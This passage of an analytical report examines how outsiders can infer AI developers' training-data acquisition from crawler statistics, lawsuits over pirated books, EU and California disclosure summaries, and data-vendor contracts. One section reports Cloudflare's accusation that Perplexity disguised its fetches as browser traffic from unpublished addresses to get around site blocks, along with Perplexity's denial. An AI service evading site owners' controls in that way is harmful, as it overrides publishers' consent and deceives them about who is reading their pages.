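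Chen and colleagues also concluded that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt when they fetch pages for users, because only Claude-User requested the file. Their experiment shows that ChatGPT-User did not read the rules, but it could not show ChatGPT-User breaking one, because both test sites allowed everything. OpenAI's documentation says the rules may not apply to fetches that a person initiates. ChatGPT-User's behaviour seems to have changed since early 2025, when it read the file on the Duke site and obeyed the full ban.

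### Why training was 80% of one count and 52% of another

Cloudflare sorts AI crawlers by purpose, based on operators' disclosures and industry sources, and publishes the results on its Radar site. In July 2025, it classified 79% of requests from AI-only crawlers as training, up from 72% a year earlier. Search made up 17% and fetching pages for users about 3%. Weiss and colleagues reported that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training, "up from 22%" in spring 2025.

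The 2025 and 2026 figures for training can't be compared directly because, as Chowdhury noted, the two counts have different denominators. The 2025 count left out Googlebot and Bingbot, while the 2026 count includes them in a mixed-purpose category that accounts for over 36% of requests. The apparent fall in training's share from 79% to 52% is therefore misleading, as is the apparent rise from 22% to 52%.

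TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) can be used to check this explanation. TechnologyChecker is a vendor's blog, but it publishes dated extracts from Cloudflare's public data. The first five rows below are its figures as of July 2026, and the last row excludes mixed-purpose crawlers from the total.

| Purpose | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 28.7% | 44.9% |
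| Mixed purpose | 65.1% | 43.0% |
| Search | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Fetches for users | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Undeclared | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Training, as a share of everything except mixed purpose | 82% | 79% |

The 82% in the last row matches Cloudflare's own figure for AI-only crawlers in the six months to July 2025, so mixed-purpose crawlers account for the gap between the two counts. In the same row, training's share of requests from the other crawlers barely changed in a year. Training's share of all requests rose because mixed-purpose crawlers made up less of the total.

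The mixed-purpose category fell from 55.59% of requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 38.86% a year later because Googlebot and Bingbot sent a smaller share of requests. TechnologyChecker thinks it fell because operators split their crawlers into more specific ones, but in its own figures the same three crawlers make up the whole category in both periods. In the third quarter of 2025, Googlebot had 41.94% of requests, Bingbot 11.90% and Apple's Applebot 1.75%.

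Starting the comparison in spring 2025 also makes the increase look larger. Googlebot's crawling peaked in late April 2025, according to Belson, and this lowered every other crawler's share. Weiss and colleagues don't say which weeks they mean by spring, and their 22% is well below the 28.7% for the whole second quarter.

The 79% figure shows that AI-only crawlers mostly collect training data, but it excludes the largest crawler. The 52% figure is a minimum for training's share of crawling in June 2026. If every mixed-purpose request also supplied training, the share would be about 88%. The equivalent range for the second quarter of 2025 is 29% to 94%. Because the two ranges overlap, the figures cannot show whether training's share rose or fell.

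Cloudflare also changes how it labels crawlers. When TechnologyChecker downloaded the data again in October 2026, training's share for the second quarter had risen from 44.9% to 49.9%, and search's had fallen from 9.1% to 4.1%. The shift of about 5.1 points matches Amazonbot's share for that quarter, so Cloudflare had almost certainly moved that crawler from search to training. Under the new labels, training's share of crawler traffic, excluding mixed-purpose traffic, fell from 93% to 88% over the year, so the conclusion stays the same.

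### Shares by crawler, and why a share can mislead

TechnologyChecker's latest full quarter of Cloudflare data has no dominant training crawler. The purposes in this table follow Cloudflare's current labels.

| Crawler | Purpose | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Mixed | 41.9% | 23.8% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 10.3% | 13.2% |
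| GPTBot | Training | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Bingbot | Mixed | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Applebot | Mixed | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Amazonbot | Training | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Bytespider | Training | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude-SearchBot | Search | Outside the top ten | 3.3% |
| All others | Various | 3.9% | 12.3% |

For October 2026, SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026) puts training crawlers as a group at 43.6%, mixed-purpose crawlers at 39.3% and search crawlers at 11.6%.

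GPTBot's share fell by a third over the year, but OpenAI may not have collected less, because the share also depends on how much other crawlers collect. If total crawling doubled over the same period, GPTBot would have sent 32% more requests in 2026 than in 2025.

Analysts need a total, ideally for a fixed set of sites, to convert a crawler's share into a volume. Cloudflare reported that crawling by AI and search companies on a fixed set of customers' sites was 4% higher in July 2025 than a year before. GPTBot's share of this kind of crawling rose from 4.7% to 11.7% over that year, so its requests must have increased to about 2.6 times their earlier level. Bytespider's share fell from 14.1% to 2.4%, which implies that its requests fell by about 82%.

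A crawler's share also depends on which other crawlers are counted. In July 2025, GPTBot accounted for 11.7% of crawling by AI and search companies combined, but 28.1% of crawling by AI-only crawlers. An analyst who compared the smaller figure from one report with the larger figure from the next would mistake this difference in what was counted for growth in GPTBot's share.

### The crawl-to-refer ratio

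Cloudflare also publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, which compares the number of pages a company's crawlers request with the number of visitors the company sends to websites:

crawl-to-refer ratio = requests for web pages by the company's crawlers ÷ page visits that arrive through links on the company's services

Anthropic's crawl-to-referral ratio fell 87%, from 286,930 in January 2025 to 38,066 in July. The fall could reflect more referrals rather than a sharp reduction in crawling. Claude gained web search in March 2025, at first for paying users in the United States, and Anthropic had extended it to everyone by May. Claude's answers then included links, and people began to click on them.

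Belson found that ClaudeBot's traffic roughly doubled in the first half of 2025. Even so, Cloudflare's ratio of crawls to referrals for Anthropic fell by 75% between January and June, so the number of visitors that Claude sent to websites must have increased about eightfold.

A low ratio doesn't mean that a company collects little data, either. ByteDance, which trains its own large models, had a ratio of 0.9 in July 2025, meaning that its crawlers requested 0.9 pages for every visitor it sent to websites.

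Measurement problems make the ratio even less useful for tracking training. When a company sends very few visitors, a small change in their number moves the ratio a lot. Belson gives this as the likely reason for Anthropic's erratic figures in early 2025. Visits from phone apps often don't show where the visitor came from, so the ratio can overstate the imbalance. The ratio also varies by type of site. In the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's ratio was nearly 50,000 across all sites but 2,500 for news sites.

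### What one site and a large network can infer

A site owner can calculate the most text a crawler could have taken from the site. GPTBot downloaded about 0.25 gigabytes from the 36 Duke websites in 40 days. The ten-trillion-token collection described earlier takes up 40 terabytes, or 160,000 times as much. The owner can also see which subjects a crawler requests most, and may be the first to notice a new crawler name. A declared training crawler from a company with no known model would be a strong signal that the company was preparing to train one.

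A single site is a poor guide to how much a developer crawls overall. In the Duke logs from early 2025, Meta's training crawler made ten times as many visits as GPTBot, but across Cloudflare's network that July, GPTBot sent more requests than Meta's crawler. The mix of crawlers also varies by type of site. ClaudeBot and GPTBot sent nearly half of all AI crawler requests in the first week of August 2025, but on news sites the five busiest crawlers had similar shares. One of those five was ChatGPT-User, which doesn't collect training data.

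The owner of a single site also can't tell whether a sudden rise in requests means the crawler is collecting more everywhere or has found a section of the site it had missed. Cloudflare can distinguish the two by checking whether the same crawler sped up on millions of other sites, since more than 20% of the web uses its network.

Even so, Cloudflare's customers are not a random sample of websites. They include 36% of the most visited sites, and some chose Cloudflare to control crawlers. The company also has a commercial interest in the figures it publishes because, as Chowdhury points out, it sells a remedy for the problem they show.

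Even a record of every request on the web wouldn't show how much training depends on each crawler. CCBot, which collects pages for the public archive Common Crawl, made 0.1% of AI-only requests in July 2025. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that datasets derived from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

### How default blocking changes the record

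Until recently, most site owners let AI crawlers in because they had never decided whether to block them. Cloudflare introduced a one-click block in September 2024, and more than a million customers had switched it on by July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare to let customers block AI web crawlers*. On July 1, 2025, Cloudflare announced in *Content Independence Day* that it would block AI training crawlers by default on new domains.

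A year later, Lee and Becker announced separate controls for search, training and "agent" traffic in *Your site, your rules*. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) defines agents as automated activity in real time, so the category includes fetching pages to answer users' questions. Cloudflare announced that, for domains that joined from September 15, 2026, it would block training and agent traffic by default on pages with advertising. It would also judge a mixed-purpose crawler by its most restricted purpose, so a publisher that blocks training would also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot, as *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains.

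Unlike robots.txt, these blocks don't depend on the crawler's cooperation. Cloudflare refuses the request on its own machines, so the request never reaches the site's server. An owner who reads only the server's log would see no more requests from GPTBot and might conclude that OpenAI had stopped trying to crawl the site, while Cloudflare could still see the requests.

Blocking also weakens the link between requests and copied pages. Radar measures shares of requests, and a refused request delivers no text. Some crawlers send more requests after a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's user fetchers stopped after one refusal, while xAI's sent several requests at once. A rise in requests could therefore mean that a developer is collecting more data or that more sites are blocking its crawler.

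Declared purposes may become less reliable too. When sites allow search crawlers but block training crawlers, a developer has a reason to collect more pages under its search crawler's name. Search crawlers' share of requests rose from 5.0% in June 2026 to 10.5% in September, according to TechnologyChecker's provisional figures. The growth of AI search could easily explain this rise, but so could developers moving work from their training crawlers to their search crawlers, and request counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

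The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* describes the new rules as a way to push operators to split their crawlers by purpose. If Google split Googlebot, up to a quarter of all AI crawler requests would leave the mixed-purpose category. The published share of requests for training could then jump within weeks, even if Google fetched the same pages as before.

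## Data acquired without a visible crawl or contract

Declared crawlers and announced licences are the easiest forms of data acquisition to see, but a developer can gather a lot of text without either. Some other methods are ordinary, such as downloading a public archive or training on customers' conversations. Others, such as copying pirated books, have led to lawsuits. In principle, someone outside the developer could have noticed each of these, often years before the public learned of it.

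### Undeclared crawlers

An undeclared crawler identifies itself as an ordinary web browser or uses IP addresses that its operator does not publish. The site's owner can see the requests immediately but does not know who sent them. The timing of the requests may still show that they are automated, since a person is unlikely to load pages around the clock for five days.

*Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP* (Hoetzlein, 2025) applied this idea to the website logs of the Community Science Institute, which publishes water-quality measurements from Ithaca, New York. The site received over 150,000 page requests in 20 days. Hoetzlein plotted the requests by time and address and found long, regular lines, some of them from single addresses that fetched pages around the clock. Hoetzlein estimated from these patterns that AI crawlers and other bots sent 80% to 95% of the traffic.

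Hoetzlein then wrote software that blocks an address if, for example, it makes more than 100 requests in a day or stays active for more than six hours. It applies similar tests to groups of neighbouring addresses, because some operators spread their requests over many machines. The software would have removed 94% of the traffic, which Hoetzlein treats as support for the original estimate. But the two figures are not independent, because Hoetzlein chose the thresholds by trial and judged the results on plots of the same logs.

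The study's logs show that bots sent most of the traffic, but the evidence that those bots served AI is weaker. The logs contain almost nothing about who was training a model. Hoetzlein reasons that a website about local water has few human readers abroad, yet the requests came from all over the world. Search engines or security scanners could just as well have sent them. The institute also offers tools for bulk downloads, and a scientist's script would look equally mechanical. Hoetzlein acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish between bots collecting pages for search engines, for databases and for AI training.

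A crawler's purpose can also be unclear even when its name is known. In late July 2024, Meta listed a crawler for AI training data on a web page for developers without announcing it, Fortune (2024) reported. By then Meta had released several generations of its Llama models. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had run another crawler, Facebook External Hit, "for years" for different purposes over time, such as link previews, but did not say whether training was one of them. Site owners had that crawler in their logs, and most would have assumed it was fetching previews.

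### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025), Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare accused the AI search company of disguising some of its requests. Several Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers.

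The Cloudflare team registered new domains that no search engine had indexed. They disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt, blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, and then asked Perplexity about the sites. It answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare traced this to requests that were disguised as Chrome browser traffic and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. It estimated that Perplexity sent 20 to 25 million declared requests and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones a day, across tens of thousands of domains. When the team repeated the test with ChatGPT, OpenAI's software stopped making requests after the first refusal. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

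In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity rejected the accusation, claiming that Cloudflare had confused it with Browserbase, a firm that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, which would be at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity. It also argued that its software fetches a page only in response to a user's question, and that this differs from crawling.

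Perplexity's reply addresses the 3 to 6 million requests better than it addresses the test pages. Cloudflare attributed the requests using machine learning and network signals that it did not publish, so outsiders cannot check the attribution, and Browserbase has many other customers. But Perplexity did not explain how its service had read the test pages after Cloudflare blocked its declared crawlers. Chowdhury cites the episode but does not resolve the dispute.

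The best-documented accusation of undeclared crawling, made by Cloudflare against Perplexity, concerns live access. If Cloudflare's numbers are right, an analyst who counted only declared requests would have missed between 11% and 23% of Perplexity's traffic. The missing requests would not be evidence of training, because Cloudflare triggered the fetches by asking questions, and Perplexity stated that it neither stores such pages nor trains on them.

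### Hired scraping firms

A developer can also pay another company to fetch pages. TollBit (2025), which sells publishers tools for managing AI bots, describes firms that rent cloud browsers to AI developers and says publishers cannot tell their visits from ordinary human traffic. Even a site owner who recognises the scraping firm does not learn which customer it is working for, a problem Cloudflare also had with Browserbase.

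Only staff at the scraping firm and the developer know about the arrangement. Their contract doesn't involve the publisher, so nobody has a commercial reason to announce it. The public is likely to hear of such an arrangement only through a leak or a lawsuit.

### Common Crawl and old in-house crawls

A developer can download the Common Crawl archive, which goes back to 2008, instead of crawling the web. A site's owner can see visits from CCBot, the archive's crawler, but not who later downloads the copy. The archive's host might notice a very large download, but a developer can instead copy a filtered version published by another organisation, such as FineWeb from the AI company Hugging Face.

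Blocking CCBot only prevents future collection. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in September 2025 that 9.5% of the million most visited websites disallowed CCBot. In their sample of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from Common Crawl's archive, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their domains had barred Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. A developer can still get that text by downloading the older releases, and the download does not appear in the sites' logs.

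There is also some dispute about how the archive collects pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which CCBot obeyed robots.txt. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. Both can be true, because robots.txt and paywalls are separate mechanisms. If so, the archive contains articles that some publishers thought only subscribers could read.

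Developers also keep their own old crawls. Google has copied the web for its search engine since the 1990s, long before it trained language models, and site owners welcomed the visits. They could have detected the copying at the time, but they could not have known that the pages might later be used for training. Few of them will have kept their server logs from those years.

### Pirated and purchased books

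Books are a good test of how much outsiders miss, because lawsuits have forced two developers to hand over internal records. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case three authors brought in August 2024, describes Anthropic's acquisitions. Court filings in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which authors brought in July 2023, describe Meta's downloads. Many of those filings were unsealed in early 2025.

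| Developer | What it acquired | When | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Books3, a set of about 196,000 pirated books | Early 2021 | 2024 | About three years |
| Anthropic | At least five million pirated copies from Library Genesis | June 2021 | 2025 | About four years |
| Anthropic | At least two million pirated copies from Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | 2025 | About three years |
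| Anthropic | Millions of printed books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | 2025 | About a year |
| Meta | Pirated books from Library Genesis | From 2022 | Early 2025 | At least two years |
| Meta | Over 80 terabytes from pirate libraries through Anna's Archive | 2024 | Early 2025 | About a year or less |

The delays are measured from purchase or download to publication. Anthropic released four generations of Claude between the first download and the 2025 order. Meta, by contrast, disclosed one of its collections itself when its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the sources, and this disclosure helped the authors sue.

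Other people could have noticed some of this at the time. Participants in a peer-to-peer network can see the address of a computer downloading files from them, though not necessarily who is behind it. Anthropic's print purchases were more conspicuous. In February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, then spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often used ones. Contractors cut off the bindings, then scanned and discarded the pages. Booksellers and scanning companies therefore knew that somebody was buying and destroying books in bulk. But a single bookseller would have seen only a few large orders, and authors had no part in second-hand sales.

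Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. A developer that wants books now has a strong reason to buy them second-hand, which involves no publisher, licence or crawler.

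Court records are much more detailed than announcements and logs, but they cover only developers that have been sued. A plaintiff usually needs some evidence before filing, so the cases over-represent developers that had already revealed some. A settlement before trial also stops further documents from coming out.

### Customers' data

A developer with a popular product can train on what its users write. Outsiders can't observe this collection because the text never crosses anyone else's server, but they can read the privacy policy. Anthropic changed Claude's policy on August 29, 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. Before the change, Anthropic trained on conversations only if users opted in. From September 25, it could train on them unless users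 opted out.

In April 2025, Meta gave about six weeks' notice that it would train AI models on European users' public posts and comments, and on their conversations with its Meta AI chatbot, from May 27 (Fortune, 2025). Users could opt out, and Meta excluded private WhatsApp messages.

Users and regulators therefore learned about this source before the developer could use it, but only learned about the books years after the fact. However, a policy only grants permission and does not show how many users opted out, how much user text was left after filtering, or which model the developer trained on it.

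### What the EU requires developers to publish

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to publish one, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal.

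The form covers most of the routes above. A provider must give:

- the size of the training data for each type of content, in broad bands, and the latest date of collection;
- large public datasets, by name;
- whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and whether it obtained private datasets in other ways, for example from data intermediaries;
- the names and purposes of crawlers that it ran or that others ran on its behalf, the period of collection, and the main domains crawled;
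- whether it trained on user data, and from which products;
- whether it trained on synthetic data, and which models produced it;
- any other source.

The phrase "on behalf of" means the form also covers scrapers that the provider hires. But a firm that scrapes first and sells the data later is arguably a data intermediary, so the provider could list the same pages under private datasets, where it need not name a crawler.

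Compliance began slowly. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only very brief descriptions of the training data in both companies' model documentation. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026, and many summaries appeared around that date. AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 by August 7. As of December 2, 2026, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. It also listed 46 models for which the lab thinks the law requires a summary but for which it could not find one.

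### Four summaries from 2026

The largest developers' summaries vary in what they disclose about crawling. The table draws on Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026).

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Meta, Muse Spark | Google, Gemini 3 Pro |
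|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | July 23, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | April 8, 2026 | November 2025 |
| Crawler named | ClaudeBot | GPTBot | None; a link | None; a link |
| Crawling period | March 2024 to July 2026 | About March 2013 to May 2026 | "Up to June 2026" | A knowledge cutoff of January 2025 |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl; GitHub and Hugging Face as platforms | Common Crawl | None | None |
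| Models that wrote synthetic data | Types only | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | "A collection of generative AI models" | Gemini 3 family and unnamed others |

The answer about size is the least informative, because the top band for text covers everything above 10 trillion tokens. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as one trained on 100 trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all chose this band, and Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports the same band for Google and for xAI's Grok 4.5.

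Rob Kelly's count of public deals, described earlier, had none for Anthropic by June 2026. A month later, Anthropic answered "yes" to a question about whether it had concluded commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, for both text and images. This confirmed the guess that Anthropic paid for content privately, though the company named no licensor and "yes" could mean one contract or hundreds. xAI, which also had no known licence, reported all six of the form's categories of source, including private datasets from third parties.

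OpenAI has the most public deals and gave the least clear answer. It ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no", and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content, access to non-public archives, or both. The summary therefore doesn't show how many of OpenAI's two dozen deals supplied training data. The answer is consistent with the earlier finding that many such contracts concern live access.

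For Meta's crawling, however, server logs were a better source than the company's own summary. The summary names no crawler, whereas Cloudflare's data shows Meta-ExternalAgent as the busiest training crawler in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI gives a period for GPTBot's data that starts in about March 2013, but the company was founded in December 2015 and announced the crawler in August 2023. It may have included older copies of the web obtained elsewhere, or given the dates of the pages instead of the dates of crawling. Either way, no server log could have recorded a GPTBot visit in roughly the first ten years of that thirteen-year period. Similarly, Anthropic released its first Claude models in 2023, a year before the period it gives for ClaudeBot. Text for those models must have come from an earlier crawler, archives such as Common Crawl, or other sources.

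OpenAI stopped adding crawled pages for GPT-6 Astra in May 2026, but GPTBot was still among the busiest crawlers on Cloudflare's network from July to September. If that date is right, the pages GPTBot collected in those months were for updates or for a later model. Meta's dates are hard to interpret because it gives June 2026 as the latest collection date for a model it released in April. Its summary presumably includes data for later updates.

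None of the four lists the domains it crawled, although the form asks for the main ones. Anthropic gives categories such as technical documentation and "math sites", and says the addresses include ".com, .org, and .net". AI Accountability Lab found that none of the providers it had assessed by August named the sites, and that most of those who listed Common Crawl did not give the version. Each version covers a particular period, so site owners could have used this detail to check whether their pages were included. The Lab also found no mention of any data source at issue in a current lawsuit.

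Anthropic's answer about books is true but reveals little. Under "other sources", the company wrote that "a portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts". A reader would need to know about the court order to recognise this as the scanning programme, for which Anthropic bought millions of books.

The Lab's grading method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Blankvoort is a member of the Lab's team. The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. All four of these summaries received C or C+ for transparency. Google's received C for usefulness and the others D+. Small developers of open models did much better. The French company Pleias, for example, received A+ on both for one of its summaries. The grades measure how much a provider disclosed, so a detailed summary could score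 well and still be false.

Some of the wording is also boilerplate. OpenAI reused its GPT-5.5 sentence about private datasets for GPT-6 Astra, changing only the model's name. An analyst who compared the two would learn nothing about what OpenAI had bought in between.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer collected and first used it.

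The first disclosures contained little of this. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had described their data broadly, without details of individual datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its publicly available systems in a single document and puts the size of its datasets at "trillions of tokens". That is even vaguer than the European bands, since it could mean one trillion tokens or 50 trillion.

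The date of first use could have been the most valuable item for dating a training run, because it would connect a dataset to the run. Meta explains on its transparency page that it adds data continuously, so there is no single date on which it first used all its datasets. That is probably true, but Meta could have given a date for each one. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises Anthropic's disclosure as contrary to the spirit of the law, but considers these dates an unimportant requirement. They are unimportant for checking whether training data contains dangerous material, but they would matter a great deal to someone trying to date a training run.

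Evidence from both laws arrives late. A European summary is due when the model reaches the market, and Google's is dated July 2026, more than seven months after Gemini 3 Pro's release. A developer that trains a model and never sells it does not have to publish a summary. The summaries therefore cannot help detect a training run in progress, but analysts can use them to check their earlier inferences from logs and contracts.

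### How much the visible signals miss

The visible signals miss most of the kinds of sources from which a large developer acquires data. Anthropic answered "yes" to seven: public datasets, licences, other private datasets, crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources. Server logs had shown only the crawling, and lists of public deals had shown none of the seven. Anthropic's privacy policy had disclosed the user data, and the court order had revealed the books.

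Nobody outside the developers can say what share of training data, by volume, was acquired without a visible crawl or contract, because the summaries do not divide the total between sources. The best figures are old and cover GPT-3 and the first Llama model, which OpenAI and Meta trained mostly on text from Common Crawl. For those models, a count of the developers' own crawls and licences would have missed at least four-fifths of the total. The share may be lower now that developers run large crawlers of their own, or higher if they have replaced web pages with synthetic text.

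The miss rate determines how much an analyst can conclude from finding no sign of training. The company in the earlier example had a 20% chance of pre-training a large model. Suppose it has no declared crawler and no public licence, and that 90% of companies that do not train such models also have neither. If only 5% of companies that do train them have neither, the probability falls from 20% to about 1%. If 40% have neither, it falls only to 10%. (These numbers are also invented.) The 40% miss rate is closer to the evidence for a company that can draw on Common Crawl, second-hand books and its own customers.

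## Contracts for human-made training data

A developer that trains on old archives and second-hand books can do without crawlers and publishers, but it will probably still hire people to write examples, grade answers and build practice tasks. Large developers buy much of this human data from specialised vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which hire contractors. The contracts are confidential, but filling one order can take hundreds of people outside the developer, and the order usually describes a skill the developer's model lacks.

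### One order, from specification to delivery

Suppose a developer finds that its newest model misreads commercial leases. This example is invented, but its steps match how vendors and investors describe the business. The developer already has a master agreement with a vendor, which sets general terms without committing the developer to buy anything. It now adds a statement of work for 1,000 lease-review tasks, each with a solution and a scoring guide, to be delivered in ten weekly batches. The *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026) of Innodata, a listed American vendor, describes contracts with this structure, which customers can generally end on 30 to 90 days' notice.

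The specification includes examples of the model's mistakes. The developer may also let the vendor's workers use the unreleased model. Reuters reported that Scale AI's customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with the company (*Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*).

The vendor then advertises for property lawyers without naming the customer. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, each applicant to Mercor has a 20-minute video interview with an AI. Successful applicants prove their identity, pass a background check and sign an agreement to keep the work secret and give up their rights to it. On some projects they also get access to the customer's tools, such as its Slack workspace.

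One lawyer gives the model a 40-page lease and asks whether the tenant can leave in March. The model says yes. It has missed a condition in an annex, under which a tenant who owes rent loses the right to leave early. This makes a good task, because a competent lawyer would get it right and the model does not. The lawyer writes out the correct answer and then a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points:

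- finds the clause that lets the tenant leave early: 2 points
- states that the tenant must give six months' notice: 3 points
- notices that unpaid rent cancels the right: 4 points
- cites a clause that is not in the lease: minus 3 points

If the model found the clause and the notice period but missed the unpaid rent, it would score 5 out of 9, which is partial credit for an answer that a pass-or-fail grade would record only as a failure. In training, another model usually applies the rubric, since no lawyer could grade thousands of attempts an hour.

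A second lawyer solves the task without seeing the first one's answer, and if they disagree, a reviewer corrects or discards it. The vendor also has to check that its contractors did the work themselves. Mercor makes them install time-tracking software, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and a spokeswoman said it had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

Each week the vendor delivers a batch. The developer runs its model on the tasks, returns the faulty ones and adjusts the specification. If the model reads leases well by the sixth week, the developer may cancel the remaining four batches and order tasks about insurance policies instead. The amount of data the developer receives can therefore differ from the amount in the original statement of work.

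### Types of human data

Vendors sell several products that journalists tend to lump together as "data labelling".

| Product | What people make | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Categories or short descriptions, such as captions for video clips | Describing or filtering training data at any stage; tests |
| Preference comparisons | Rankings of several answers to the same question | Post-training, to teach a model which answers people prefer |
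| Expert solutions | Complete answers for a model to imitate | Post-training |
| Rubrics | Criteria and points for scoring an answer | Reinforcement learning; tests |
| RL environments | A simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader | Reinforcement learning; tests |

A preference comparison takes a grader much less time than writing a solution, but developers need a lot of them. In the standard method, they use the rankings to train a separate reward model that gives every answer a score. They fit the scores so that

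P(a grader prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a grader will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly.

RL environments are the most elaborate product. Contrary Research gives the example of a customer-service agent, for which a vendor might build a help desk with realistic tickets, customer histories, support articles and rules for passing a case to a supervisor. An automatic grader scores how accurately and quickly the model resolves each ticket and whether it follows company policy. An order for a simulated help desk strongly suggests that the buyer wants a model that can do the job, not just answer questions about it. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs RL environments, in July 2026.

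The same material can be used to test a model instead of training it. Mercor's benchmark, APEX, began with 200 cases from banking, consulting, law and medicine, with rubrics that averaged 29 criteria. About 100 experts helped develop it. An outsider who saw Mercor recruiting those experts could not have told whether their tasks were for training a model or testing one.

Some buyers only want to evaluate models. Mercor's fundraising material lists the bank Citi among its customers, and a bank may just want to know which chatbot handles its paperwork best. Innodata also sells tests that compare a new version of a model with the previous one, and red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. A developer can't order either until it has a working model, so these orders are better evidence that a model exists than that more training is coming.

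### Job advertisements and contractors' accounts

Vendors can keep their customers secret, but not their recruitment of thousands of specialists. Mint found Mercor looking for astronomers, psychologists, industrial engineers, comedians and investment bankers. Poets could earn up to $150 an hour, and dermatologists up to $250 for helping a "healthcare partner" with its decision-support tools.

These advertisements are a public list of skills that somebody is willing to pay for. They seldom identify the buyer, and the phrase "healthcare partner" suggests a medical company at least as much as a developer of general chatbots. The number of advertisements is also a poor measure of demand, because dozens of people may be advertising the same opening. Mercor pays people $250 for referring a new contractor, and Mint reports that this has contributed to a flood of posts on LinkedIn.

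A job title can also mislead. Katie Williams, a contractor in Houston, answered an advertisement for a video editor at up to $45 an hour. She told Mint that over about six months she had captioned video clips and rated videos that a model had generated from prompts. Her account is much better evidence than the advertisement. The ratings show that one of Mercor's customers already had a working video generator, and a developer would need captioned clips to train a better one. But several large developers make video models, so her account doesn't identify the customer.

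Sometimes the customer becomes known. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) reports that Business Insider interviewed more than 60 annotators around the world. The Ukrainian article also mentions specialists in internet memes who train xAI's chatbot Grok. Because the customer is named, the job shows that xAI was paying to improve how Grok handles online humour.

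Mercor alone hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Most have signed confidentiality agreements, and many see only a small part of one project, so journalists learn more by interviewing dozens of them than by finding one well-placed source.

### What listed vendors report

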